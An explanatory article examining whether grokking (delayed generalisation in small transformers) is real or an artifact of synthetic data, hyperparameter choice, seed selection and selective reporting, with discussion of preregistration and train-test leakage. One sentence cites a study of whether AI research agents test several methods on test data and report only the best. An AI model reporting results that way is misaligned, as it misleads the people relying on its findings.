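# Is grokking a genuine effect or an artifact of dataset control, hyperparameter sweeps and selective reporting?

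## The original experiments and what they reported

Grokking, also called delayed generalisation, is a pattern in the training of neural networks. A network soon becomes accurate on its training examples but does no better than chance on examples it wasn't trained on. After much more training, it becomes accurate on those too. The term comes from *Grokking* (2021), which Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI presented at a workshop on mathematical reasoning at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Later work mostly cites the January 2022 version (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022).

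The finding drew attention because it went against ordinary practice, but it also drew suspicion. Power and colleagues made their own data, chose the training settings and chose which learning curve to print first, so a critic can ask how much of the effect would remain if someone else had made those choices. Answering that requires first knowing what they did and how much of it they disclosed.

### Training, held-out examples and overfitting

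A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step, a program runs a batch of examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers (the loss), and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Researchers keep part of the data out of training. They use held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on that part, to check whether the network has found a rule or only stored answers. In a September 2022 talk at OpenAI, transcribed in Girl Geek X's *OpenAI Lightning Talks (Video + Transcript)* (2022), lead author Alethea Power compared training examples to classroom teaching and held-out examples to pop quizzes, except that the network learns nothing from the quiz and can take the same one again five minutes later.

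A network overfits when it keeps improving on the training data while its performance on held-out data stalls or gets worse. Engineers typically stop training at that point, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024). Networks trained on arithmetic often overfit so badly that they get every training problem right and every held-out problem wrong. Power compared this to a child who has learned to answer "ten" to "six plus four" but has no idea how to add. On the usual view, more training on the same examples would not help such a network.

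### Filling the gaps in an operation table

The experiments' data are tables of binary operations, which are rules that take two inputs and return one output. Many of the operations come from modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 11 plus 3 is 2. Modulo 97, the clock has 97 positions, numbered 0 to 96. Division also works when the modulus is a prime number, and *x* divided by *y* is the number that gives *x* when multiplied by *y* on the clock.

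A table for division modulo 5 is small enough to print. Question marks stand for the held-out half of the entries.

| *x* ÷ *y* (mod 5) | *y* = 1 | *y* = 2 | *y* = 3 | *y* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 0 | 0 | ? | 0 | ? |
| *x* = 1 | ? | 3 | ? | 4 |
| *x* = 2 | 2 | 1 | ? | ? |
| *x* = 3 | ? | 4 | 1 | ? |
| *x* = 4 | 4 | ? | ? | 1 |

Anyone who recognises the operation can fill every gap, while someone who has only memorised the ten visible entries has to guess. For example, the entry for 2 divided by 3 is 4, because 4 times 3 is 12, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The full table modulo 97 has 9,312 entries, so half of it gives 4,656 training examples. A random guess at a missing entry is right about once in 97 tries.

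Power and colleagues gave each element its own abstract symbol, without digits or order, so the network could learn about an element only from the equations in which it appeared. This made the task harder for the network than for a person reading the table with numerals. With meaningless labels, division modulo 97 (leaving out zero) is the same table as subtraction modulo 96 with the names changed. One check on the procedure is therefore that subtraction and division should need about the same amount of training data, and in the experiments they did.

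The network was a small transformer, the design that also underlies large language models. It had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols, which is far more than the number of training examples. To test whether it had room to memorise, Power and colleagues replaced the answers in up to 3,000 training equations with answers from other equations, so that no rule could explain them. The network still reached 100% training accuracy every time, about as quickly as before. Up to 1,000 of these outliers had little effect on held-out accuracy, but larger numbers clearly reduced it. The network could therefore have kept a pure lookup table indefinitely, so a lack of space does not explain its late improvement.

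### The headline run

The best-known curve comes from division modulo 97 with half the table as training data. Training accuracy was close to perfect before 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, which affects how sudden the climb looks. At the team's usual batch size of 512 examples, a million steps is more than 100,000 passes through the training set.

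The loss on held-out examples rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000, then began to fall. An engineer who followed the textbook rule of stopping when that loss starts to rise would have ended the run after a ten-thousandth of its eventual length and seen ordinary overfitting.

The team changed two of its usual settings for this headline run. In most experiments, they used weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step and so favours solutions with small weights, and trained for up to 100,000 steps. Here they turned weight decay off and allowed a million steps. They explained in the appendix that this was "for emphasizing how late into the optimization process the generalization can begin". They did not mention either change in the figure's caption.

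The headline run omitted weight decay, the most effective aid to generalisation the researchers tried. When they compared training methods on another task, adding weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, relative to most of the alternatives. The thousandfold delay is a real measurement, but the researchers chose the conditions in order to show a long delay, so it is poor evidence of how long the delay typically is. The network did eventually generalise without explicit pressure towards small weights, which a run with weight decay could not have shown.

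### Timing and the amount of data

A stronger but less famous result concerns the group S₅, the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The group's operation is doing one rearrangement after another, so its table has 14,400 entries. Power and colleagues varied the training fraction, the share of the table used for training, and recorded how many steps the network took to reach 99% held-out accuracy. They ran seven seeds. A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights, so runs that differ only in their seed show how much the outcome depends on chance.

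When the training fraction was near 25 to 30%, 1% less training data raised the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. If that means one percentage point, as the context suggests, cutting the fraction from 30% to 25% multiplies the time by between five and eight. The time to 99% *training* accuracy stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. It tended to fall as the data shrank, since a smaller table is quicker to memorise, and this further widened the gap between memorisation and generalisation.

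The delay grew steadily as the researchers reduced the training data, and they report a median over several runs, so a lucky run does not explain the relation. They saw a similar pattern on every task where they could get the network to generalise at all, with training time rising roughly exponentially as the data shrank.

The same result also supports the sceptic's case, because whoever chooses the training fraction also determines the length of the gap. Power and colleagues were open about this, calling late generalisation typical for all their operations when the dataset was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise within the step budget. With larger datasets, they wrote, the training and held-out curves "tend to track each other more closely". By their account, someone who trained only on large shares of the table might never have noticed grokking.

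### What the team disclosed about its choices

Hyperparameters are settings that a researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), the strength of weight decay and the batch size. A researcher can steer the outcome by choosing any of these settings. The main experiments differed in their settings and repetitions as follows.

| Experiment | Task | Step budget | Weight decay | Seeds |
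|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline learning curve | Division modulo 97, half the table | 1,000,000 | None | 3, with one example on show |
| Time to generalise | S₅ | 500,000 | Usual setting | 7 |
| Comparison of operations | About a dozen operations | 100,000 | Usual setting | 3 |
| Comparison of training methods | S₅ | 100,000 | Varied | 3 |

The team tuned the hyperparameters on two tasks, modular addition and S₅, and chose settings that balanced good performance on S₅ with simplicity. For instance, they did not gradually lower the learning rate, although doing so sometimes improved results. They do not report how many configurations they tried. The settings for most of the other operations, including division, were tuned on different tasks, which gives some protection against fitting them to each result. The S₅ timing curve does not have this protection because S₅ was one of the tasks used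 for tuning.

They also reported that the learning rate had to lie within one order of magnitude for generalisation to happen. Outside that window, the network failed to generalise within the budget. This shows that the outcome is fragile, but it doesn't suggest that a hyperparameter sweep produced the delay. The team was tuning for networks that learned the rule, and settings that do this well should, if anything, shorten the delay. The headline run is the only one for which they said they had chosen settings to lengthen it.

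Three seeds can show that a result was not a single accident, but they are too few to estimate how often it occurs. One experiment in the appendix gives some idea of how much results vary between seeds. The team trained networks on S₅ that differed only in their seeds, and stopped them all at a step count where roughly half had reached high held-out accuracy. They wanted to see whether the successful networks sat in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm, and found a rank correlation of about −0.80 between sharpness and held-out accuracy. Because training stopped at that point, the experiment cannot show whether the remaining networks would have generalised later or not at all.

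Another limit is that the team's measure of success across operations did not capture delay. For each operation and training fraction, they recorded the best held-out accuracy within 100,000 steps and averaged it over the three seeds. A network that generalised at once would score the same as one that generalised after 90,000 steps. Taking the best point of each run also makes the results look slightly better. For most operations, the evidence that generalisation came late is the team's statement that this was typical near the smallest workable dataset. They did not set a criterion for grokking and count the runs that met it.

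On some operations, the network never generalised within the training budget, even with 95% of the table as training data. On one of these, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, it memorised the examples but found no pattern. It did generalise on an operation that divides when *y* is odd and subtracts when *y* is even. Symmetric operations such as addition, where the order of the inputs makes no difference, tended to need less data than closely related ones without the symmetry. The failed operations serve as a rough control because they went through the same procedure as the others. They show that long training and a small table are not enough to produce a late rise in held-out accuracy, and that something about the operation has to suit the network. Publishing the failures also made it harder to accuse the team of showing only the tasks that worked, though nobody outside OpenAI can know whether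 the list of operations is complete.

### How the researchers noticed it

The 2022 paper doesn't describe how the effect was discovered, but Power did in a talk at OpenAI. The team had been training networks on arithmetic, and as usual the networks memorised the training examples perfectly but failed on held-out ones. Then a colleague went on vacation and forgot to stop a run. When he came back a week later, the network had become accurate on the held-out examples. According to Quanta Magazine, automatic testing alerted the rest of the team to the jump in accuracy.

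MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) gives a slightly different version, in which Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to find out how many sums a model needed to see before it could add any two numbers, and accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours. Communications of the ACM's *Training Neural Networks to Grok* also describes an accident. The versions differ on who forgot and for how long, but agree that the long run was unintended. All of them seem to rely on the memories of the people involved, and no log of the original run is public. Welch Labs, which made the educational video *The most complex model we actually understand* (2025), tried to reach the team about the story without success.

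If the story of the forgotten run is right, it weakens one version of the charge against grokking, that researchers searched through settings until they found a striking curve. Nobody can search for an effect they do not know about, and someone had presumably chosen the run's settings for a different purpose. The run also continued past the point where researchers normally stop. Researchers who stop at the first sign of overfitting will miss any late recovery, so the absence of earlier reports is only weak evidence that the effect is rare.

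A sceptic could fairly give the accidental discovery little weight, because a group that trains many networks will sooner or later see something odd, and people remember the odd run and forget the dull ones. The accident is also not evidence about the later experiments, when the team knew what it was looking for, tuned its settings and extended the headline run to a million steps. But Power said in the talk that the team recreated the effect many times, on a wide variety of tasks, with two completely independent implementations. OpenAI also released the code, and the experiments are small enough to run on a single GPU, so outsiders could easily check the result, as many later did.

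### How general they said it was

The paper's claims are mostly modest. Power and colleagues wrote that networks generalise long after overfitting "in some situations", and that held-out accuracy "sometimes" begins a sudden rise. They presented small operation tables as convenient for studying generalisation because the effect is much more pronounced there than on natural data such as images or text. They did not report grokking on natural data. They left to future work whether longer training also makes up for fewer examples on other datasets.

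They were tentative about the cause, conjecturing that the random noise from training on small batches gradually pushes the network towards flatter and simpler solutions. They also thought the effect might be distinct from double descent, a known pattern in which held-out loss falls, rises and falls again. Their reasons were that the second fall came so long after the training loss had become very small, and that held-out accuracy, unlike held-out loss, did not get worse in the meantime.

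Their claims about architecture went further than their experiments. They wrote that improvement after overfitting occurs "for a range of models, optimizers, and dataset sizes", and that they believed the phenomena they studied did not depend on the network's architecture. They varied the optimiser and the dataset size, but every experiment in the paper used the same two-layer transformer, with at most some added noise or dropout (a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training). They even suspected that symmetric operations had an advantage partly because a transformer can easily ignore the order of its inputs.

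## How choices of data, settings and runs could produce the result

Power and colleagues made their own data, tried many settings and decided when to stop. This gave them many chances to find a striking curve, and readers see only the curves in the paper. The methodological case against grokking starts from work in the early 2010s by psychologists and statisticians, who showed how much this kind of freedom can mislead honest researchers.

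### How flexible choices produce false findings

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) reported an experiment with an impossible result. Twenty undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental song, then gave their dates of birth. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others. The p-value was 0.04, so if the song had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time. Psychologists conventionally accept anything below 5%. The experiment was real and the reported numbers were true, but the researchers got the result by making ordinary choices about data and analysis and reporting the ones that worked.

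"False-Positive Psychology" calls choices about how to collect and analyze data "researcher degrees of freedom" and uses simulations to measure how they affect the rate of false positives. The simulations drew 15,000 sets of random numbers with no effect in them and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant at the 5% level. A single test fixed in advance would be significant 5% of the time.

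| Choice left open | False positives | Rough counterpart in a grokking experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two outcome measures to use, or both | 9.5% | Accuracy or loss; one success threshold or another |
| Whether to add ten observations per group when the first twenty show nothing | 7.7% | More training steps, or more seeds, after a disappointing result |
| Whether to adjust for gender | 11.7% | Counting the delay in steps or in passes through the data |
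| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% | Leaving out operations, training fractions or settings |
| All four | 60.7% | |

Checking results more often before deciding whether to stop makes a false positive more likely. In a simulation, a researcher who began with ten people per group, tested again after adding one person to each group, and stopped at the first significant result or at fifty per group got a false positive 22% of the time. Training a network is similar, since someone watches a curve and decides whether to continue.

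Simmons and colleagues blamed unclear standards combined with the wish for a result, and did not think most researchers were cheating. They proposed six disclosure rules for authors, which included fixing the stopping rule before collecting data, reporting every condition, even those that failed, and showing what the results would be with any excluded observations put back. Power and colleagues met part of this standard by publishing the operations that failed, but fell short by not saying how many configurations they had tried.

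Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that multiple comparisons can be a problem even when a researcher performs only one analysis, if different data would have led to a different analysis. They discussed a study that found women at peak fertility more likely to wear red or pink. A pattern for only red or only pink would also have fitted the theory, and researchers working on similar questions used different definitions of the fertile days. Each choice can seem to the researcher like the only sensible one.

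The same thing could happen with grokking. Suppose a researcher trains one network on half of an addition table. If held-out accuracy rises late, she writes up the result. If it rises together with training accuracy, she cuts the training fraction to 30%, reasoning correctly that the effect is easier to see with less data. If it rises late but slowly, she reports the time to reach 99%, which gives a longer delay than the time to reach 50%. Each decision is defensible, and she may make only one of them, but most of the possible outcomes lead to a paper about grokking. Gelman later stressed, in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), that forking paths arise in preparing data as well as in analysing it. With a synthetic dataset, the researcher also chooses the operation, the table size and the encoding of the entries.

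Gelman and Loken also limited their argument to small effects, small samples and noisy measurements. They wrote that multiplicity "would not be a huge problem" where real differences are large and measurement error is small. Whether their criticism weakens the evidence for grokking therefore depends on how large the late rise in held-out accuracy is compared with the noise in that measurement.

### Luck and selection in machine learning

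Training results vary enough by chance to make the worry reasonable. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) studied five tasks involving images, text and proteins, changing one source of randomness at a time and training 200 networks for each. The choice of which examples went into the training data caused the most variance, and the starting weights generally caused less than half as much. Hyperparameter searches that started slightly differently ended with different settings, which added about as much variance as the starting weights did.

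In one set of simulations, comparing two methods by a single run of each showed a difference that did not exist about 10% of the time and missed a meaningful one about 75% of the time. Repeating the runs helps less if only the starting weights change. In the accompanying case studies, any number of such repetitions was worth at most about two fully independent runs. A grokking study that uses many seeds but only one split of the table into training and test data therefore captures only part of the variation due to chance.

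A researcher can also exploit this luck deliberately by reporting only the seeds that favour a new method, which *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) calls "seed hacking". The paper simulates this by drawing ten runs from a pool of 500 and keeping the best three.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much this kind of selection can improve results, using 2,047 datasets of ordinary tabular data. He used AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reporting the best of ten seeds raised AUC by 0.137 on average when he cut datasets to 50 rows, but by only 0.007 at 5,000 rows. The gain grew with the logarithm of the number of seeds, so each extra seed added less than the one before. Switching among six standard metrics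 also changed which of two models came out ahead on 31% of the 100 datasets where he tested this.

These gains are far smaller than a rise from 1% to nearly 100%, but Roth's explanation of them does not fully apply to grokking. In his experiments, models trained with different seeds were about equally good, and picking the best mostly selected for measurement error. In grokking, one seed may produce a network that has learned the rule while another produces one that has only memorised. Reporting only the successful seed would then give a result that is accurate for that network but not representative of the other runs.

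Each added choice also multiplies the number of possible experiments. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about the choice of prompt, model, sampling method and metric in tests of AI agents. For grokking, a modest grid of twelve operations, five training fractions, four weight decay strengths, four learning rates and three seeds requires 2,880 runs, from which a paper may print a dozen curves. Automating the work does not remove the risk of selective reporting. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examines whether AI systems that carry out research run several methods on the test data and report only the best.

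### Three kinds of artifact and a different complaint

Critics who call grokking an artifact can mean several things, and evidence that answers one charge may have no bearing on another.

| Objection | What it alleges | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection artifact | Researchers picked the runs or conditions on show from many | Fresh runs at the published settings, all of them counted, rarely repeat the result | Other teams repeat it in most of their runs |
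| Measurement artifact | The delay comes from the metric, threshold or plot axis | Other reasonable measures show steady progress with no delay | The delay remains with other metrics and thresholds and on an ordinary axis |
| Set-up artifact | The delay is repeatable but needs unusual data or settings | It disappears when someone replaces the unusual ingredient with an ordinary one | It persists across ordinary data, starting weights and training methods |
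| Real but unimportant | The delay exists but does not matter outside the laboratory | Thorough searches of ordinary training find nothing like it, and studying it yields nothing useful elsewhere | It turns up in ordinary training, or work on it improves other methods |

Replication guards against selective reporting, but it doesn't show whether a result depends on an unusual set-up. If a delay appears only because the researcher scaled up the starting weights, anyone who copies the settings will see it every time. Similarly, laboratories that all plot accuracy on a logarithmic axis can reproduce the same measurement artifact.

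Selective reporting can exaggerate how common a real effect is. If a quarter of the new runs in a replication show a late rise to near-perfect accuracy, the rise is real, but a paper that showed only such runs made it look more typical than it is.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, drew together several of these objections. Two were about set-up. They noted that researchers had produced grokking on other kinds of data by making the starting weights much larger, and that hiding the useful information in an awkward encoding could also produce it. A third was about measurement, since plots of loss often look less striking than plots of accuracy. They accepted that grokking happens, but their main position was that it is an edge case, a surprising behaviour that doesn't trouble people who build practical systems. They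 argued that explaining it for its own sake may be no more useful than solving a puzzle.

Proving that grokking occurs does not answer that complaint. Their own examples answer part of it, since they credit work on grokking with exposing numerical errors in softmax (the standard function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities) and producing a more stable replacement. An effect that is rare in practice can therefore still lead to a useful repair. The complaint is a judgement about value, and someone could accept all of it without doubting any published curve.

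### What picking runs can exaggerate

Given a realistic success rate, simple probability provides most of the numbers needed to judge the charge of selective reporting. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) reports such a rate for a very small transformer trained on addition modulo 10 with 300 different seeds. In one setting, 74 of the 300 runs (25%) reached at least 70% held-out accuracy at some point in training. This criterion does not require a long delay, so the figure is strictly a rate of generalisation rather than of grokking, but it is good enough to illustrate the effect of selection.

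If each run has a 25% chance of success, a researcher who tries ten seeds has a 94% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.75^10), and one who tries three has a 58% chance. If the researcher publishes only the best curve, readers cannot tell whether the success rate was 25% or 100%.

Comparisons between conditions are even easier to get wrong. Suppose two conditions are equivalent, and a run in either has a 25% chance of success. With one run each, their results will differ 37.5% of the time. A researcher who makes five such comparisons has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one apparent difference. Ootani nearly reported some false differences. His early runs suggested that training on a GPU suppressed grokking, but over 100 paired seeds, 86 runs succeeded on a CPU and 85 on a GPU.

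Selecting runs can also make the familiar grokking curve seem typical. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) studied how brief changes in weight decay affect when networks generalise, so they needed runs with a long flat stretch and a clear rise. They trained 1,000 networks to tell whether two numbers had the same parity. They kept a run only if held-out accuracy stayed below 60% for at least 5,000 passes after training accuracy reached 99%, then rose from 55% to 75% within 1,000 passes, and ended at 95% or more.

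Only 177 of the 1,000 networks ended at 95% accuracy, and 105 met every condition. The researchers analysed the first 30 of those. On a second task, where the answer depends on three bits hidden among fifty, they also excluded runs whose accuracy dipped on the way up, and kept 24 of 508. They did not need to screen runs on modular addition because it showed clear grokking from every starting point they used.

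Lin and Wang reported this openly, and the screening suited their purpose. But a reader who saw only their 30 selected curves would think the first task produced classic grokking every time, when only about one run in ten did. The selected curves also look alike partly because runs had to meet the same criteria to be selected. The same study gives some evidence against the charge that selective reporting produces grokking, because it analyzed all 16 modular-addition runs. However, all the runs for each task used the same training examples, so they don't show how much the outcome depends on which examples are used.

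Researchers can lengthen the delay much more by changing the training fraction or the weight decay than by choosing seeds. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) repeated ten configurations with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the time to grok was typically 8% of its average, and 18% in the most variable configuration. If the times follow a bell curve, the slowest of 100 seeds should be about two and a half standard deviations above the average. Picking that seed would lengthen the delay by about 20% in a typical configuration and 45% in the most variable one, far less than the thousandfold gap in Power and colleagues' headline run.

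### What picking runs cannot fake

Small test sets can make a guessing network look accurate by chance. Suppose a task has ten equally likely answers and only 30 held-out items. A network that guesses will get three right on average, and it has a 0.8% chance of getting eight or more. If a researcher checks 150 times, across checkpoints or seeds, and the checks are independent, the chance that at least one reaches eight rises to 69%. Reporting only the best check could therefore produce a claim of "27% accuracy, nearly three times chance" for a network that is only guessing.

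By the same calculation, guessing is far less likely to produce a high score. A guessing network would need 21 of the 30 answers right to meet Ootani's 70% criterion on such a test, and the probability of that in a single look is roughly one in 170 trillion. Even over a billion independent looks, the chance of seeing it at least once is only about six in a million.

For division modulo 97, Power and colleagues held out 4,656 answers, and guessing would get about 48 of them right. The best of a million guessing networks would get around 85, or under 2%. The probability of guessing 99% of the answers correctly is about 1 in 10^9,000, so no hyperparameter sweep could be large enough to find such a network by chance.

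These figures assume that the network's errors are independent. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this assumption described the noise in their test scores well, but they warned that correlated errors widen the range of likely results. A network might, for instance, get a whole row of the table right or wrong. Such correlation matters little at such high scores. Even if the 4,656 held-out answers carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the probability of guessing 99 out of 100 correctly would be about 1 in 10¹⁹⁵.

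Choosing which runs to report can exaggerate the length of the delay, how typical it is, and how much two conditions differ. It cannot produce near-perfect accuracy on thousands of held-out answers unless the split leaks the answers, as when 3 + 5 is in the training data and 5 + 3 is in the test data. A network that had already learned the rule would not score close to chance on 4,656 answers through bad luck. So when a run stays near chance and later becomes almost perfect, the network has started to produce correct answers that it did not produce before. It is still unclear how often this happens, how long it takes under ordinary settings, and what the network has learned.

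### Preregistration as a remedy

Preregistration means fixing predictions, criteria and analyses in writing before collecting the data. It limits many of the forking choices that Gelman and Loken described, because researchers can't adapt the analysis to the result without readers noticing. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommended both preregistration and publishing negative results for work on phenomena like grokking.

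Grokking studies particularly need fixed criteria because they define success differently. Ootani used the best held-out accuracy a run reached. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) preregistered its criterion as the first check at which accuracy exceeded 95%. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) counted a run only if it finished training at 95% or above. A network that climbs to 96% and then falls back would succeed under the first two definitions and fail under the last. A researcher who chose among them after seeing the curves could raise or lower the grok rate without training another network.

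The treatment of failed runs matters as much. An average time to grok that includes only successful runs leaves out the slowest networks, those that had not generalised when training stopped. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* records such runs as taking more than 50,000 passes and, in its main comparison, counts them as 50,000. The researchers also turned off early stopping in those experiments so they could see whether a network later lost its accuracy. They disclose that they specified one analysis, of how long accuracy persisted, only after inspecting the finished runs.

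An easier safeguard is to test an idea on runs that did not inspire it. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* defined a measure of timing using seeds 0 to 14, then checked it on networks trained with seeds 15 to 29. The tests included only successful runs, so they don't cover failures, but they do guard against a measure that fits only the runs used to define it. With enough quantities to choose from, someone will find one that follows any curve. Jeffares and van der Schaar illustrated this danger with a deliberately absurd "explanation" of grokking, in which the number of primes among a network's rounded weights tracked its test performance.

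Preregistration is informative only when predictions can fail and researchers report the failures. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a language model's initial training, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. The researchers had also named in advance outcomes that would count against their claims, and two of the seven that applied occurred. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) departed from its registered plan. The researchers filed the plan on 22 August 2026, before any of their networks had finished training, and amended it twice the next day, when data already existed. They had also saved the networks at moments other than the ones they had registered. They listed these departures and downgraded the study from confirmatory to exploratory.

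Preregistration offers less protection when experiments are quick and private. In a medical trial, nobody can see the results before recruiting the patients. One of Ootani's typical runs took 67 seconds, so a dishonest researcher could do the whole experiment, register the outcome as a prediction and run it again. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes the same weakness in research with language models, which anyone can query repeatedly before registering a plan. It proposes registering predictions for a model that does not exist yet. For grokking, the nearest equivalent is a prediction about a new task or a new architecture, tested by a different team.

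Gelman and Loken did not want to confine every study to a single planned comparison, since they had learned much of what they knew by exploring data. Where preregistration is impractical, they recommended analysing all the relevant comparisons together. This is feasible with small networks, because a team can publish every run in its grid, including the uninteresting ones. Readers can then calculate how often grokking occurs.

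None of these measures detects an artifact of the set-up. If the delay depends on a peculiarity of the table or the training settings, a preregistered experiment that keeps the peculiarity will confirm the prediction each time. Researchers can detect this dependence only by changing the data and the settings.

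## Experiments that change the data

Researchers who control a synthetic dataset could produce a misleading curve, for instance if the training answers give away the held-out ones. But they can also change one property of the data at a time and measure how the delay changes, which is rarely possible with photographs or text.

### Leakage between mirrored pairs

Power and colleagues treated 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as separate equations and split them at random, so one often landed in the training set and the other in the held-out set. A network that has memorised its training equations and learned that the order of the numbers doesn't matter can then answer the held-out equation without having learned to add.

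If half of the addition table modulo 97 is used for training, the mirror image of each held-out sum has about a 50% chance of being in the training set. Of roughly 4,700 held-out sums, such a network gets about 2,330 right from their mirrors and a couple of dozen more by guessing, or 50% in all. With other splits, its score roughly equals the training fraction.

In an online discussion in 2022, a programmer who had rebuilt the addition experiment posted curves that fit this pattern. Held-out accuracy had already reached almost 50% when training accuracy hit 100%, after about 500 steps. The programmer suspected that the split had separated *x* + *y* from *y* + *x*. Another participant agreed that a network would score about 50% if it had learned only the symmetry, and said the real late generalisation came at around 1,500 steps.

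In that example, the leak made the delay look shorter because held-out accuracy began to rise early. But if a network learns late that order doesn't matter, its held-out accuracy will rise late to the fraction of the table used for training, and a study with a lenient criterion could count that as grokking. With 80% of the table in training, a network that only ignores order would pass a 70% threshold. It could not get close to 100% unless nearly the whole table was in training.

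Division mostly avoids this problem. Modulo 97, *x* ÷ *y* and *y* ÷ *x* are reciprocals, which are equal only when *x* is *y* or minus *y*. Excluding entries that are their own mirrors, only 96 of the 9,312 entries have the same answer as their mirror, so ignoring order would add about half a percentage point to held-out accuracy. A network that knew the reciprocals modulo 97 could still use the mirrored entry, but that is much more to learn. The group S₅ is also largely unaffected, since only 5% of its entries share an answer with a distinct mirror. Leakage of this kind therefore can't explain the two main results of Power and colleagues, the headline run on division and the timing curve on S₅.

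For addition, the simplest check is to score held-out pairs separately according to whether their mirror (b + a for a + b) is in the training set. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did this in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) with a small transformer trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 113. When the network first fitted every training pair, after about 200 updates, it got 28% of the held-out pairs with a training mirror right, but only 0.06% of the others. The mirrors did leak answers, but only about a fifth of the held-out pairs had one in training. In all ten runs, at least three quarters of the rise in accuracy from 10% to 90% on pairs without a training mirror came after the network had fitted the training set, and final accuracy on all held-out pairs was at least 99.9%.

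They also tried a split that kept mirrored pairs on the same side. On addition modulo 61, with 55% of the table in training, nine of ten runs met the same criterion for a late rise, and all ten ended above 98.9%. The difference from the 33% they had used with an ordinary random split is smaller than it looks, because a random 33% of the ordered pairs includes at least one version of about 55% of the unordered pairs. The training method was unusual and they had tuned it on pilot runs, so the results show that the delay can occur without the leak, but not how often it does so under common settings.

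In an earlier test, Salah and Yevick (*Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, 2024) removed one of each mirrored pair from the addition table modulo 53 and trained a network on half of what remained. Held-out accuracy still rose late, but peaked at 85%. This was probably partly due to less data, since half of the full table would have covered about 75% of the distinct sums, while half of the reduced table covers only 50%. When they raised the training fraction to 80%, the network generalised. They do not report how many seeds they ran.

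Networks also differ in when they learn the symmetry. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) found that, under standard training, a network did not consistently give the same answer to *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* for its training pairs until it grokked. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) describes learning the symmetry as a separate stage, after memorisation and before the network arranges its internal representation of the numbers. A flat early curve on addition therefore doesn't guarantee that the split is clean, because the network may not have started to use the leak yet.

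Descriptions of a split can also be misleading. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) splits the 9,409 sums modulo 97 in half for training and testing, and calls the split "disjoint-pair". No ordered pair appears on both sides, but about half of the test pairs (a, b) have their mirror (b, a) in training.

### Adding inputs that carry no information

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, produced longer delays by adding random bits to each example. The bits were unrelated to the answer, so a network that had learned the rule would ignore them, but they gave the network more ways to fit the training examples without learning the rule.

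The experiments used six operations modulo 7, including addition, subtraction and division, and a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. They added 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 bits and measured the delay as the number of passes through the data between reaching 95% training accuracy and 95% held-out accuracy. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits. The correlation between the number of bits and the logarithm of the delay was 0.92 over all six operations, and at least 0.90 for each one. Mirrored pairs, such as a + b and b + a, cannot account for this, since the correlation was also high for subtraction (0.91) and division (0.97), where order matters.

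The tables had at most 49 entries, and the p-values are what one would expect from only three runs per operation at each dose. Five doses are also too few to distinguish exponential growth from other steep growth. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its shape, because it was the same for every operation. The size of the effect also depended on the training settings. When Miller and colleagues started the networks with smaller weights, adding bits lengthened the delay less, relative to the time needed to fit the training data.

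### Under-representing part of the data

Researchers commonly induce grokking by keeping training data scarce. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), for instance, trained on 20% of the addition table because networks trained on more of it generalised without the delay. Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grokking Explained* that a mismatch between the training and test data, called a distribution shift, causes the delay, rather than scarcity itself. In their view, scarcity matters because a small sample tends to differ from the test data.

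To test this, they built a dataset with four classes, each made up of two equally distant clusters of points. The test set contained both clusters in equal numbers, but the training set contained fewer examples from some clusters. In their worked example, the training set has 2,000 examples and one cluster per class is sampled at a fifth of the normal rate, so each rare cluster gets 84 examples and each common one gets 416. They averaged results over ten runs.

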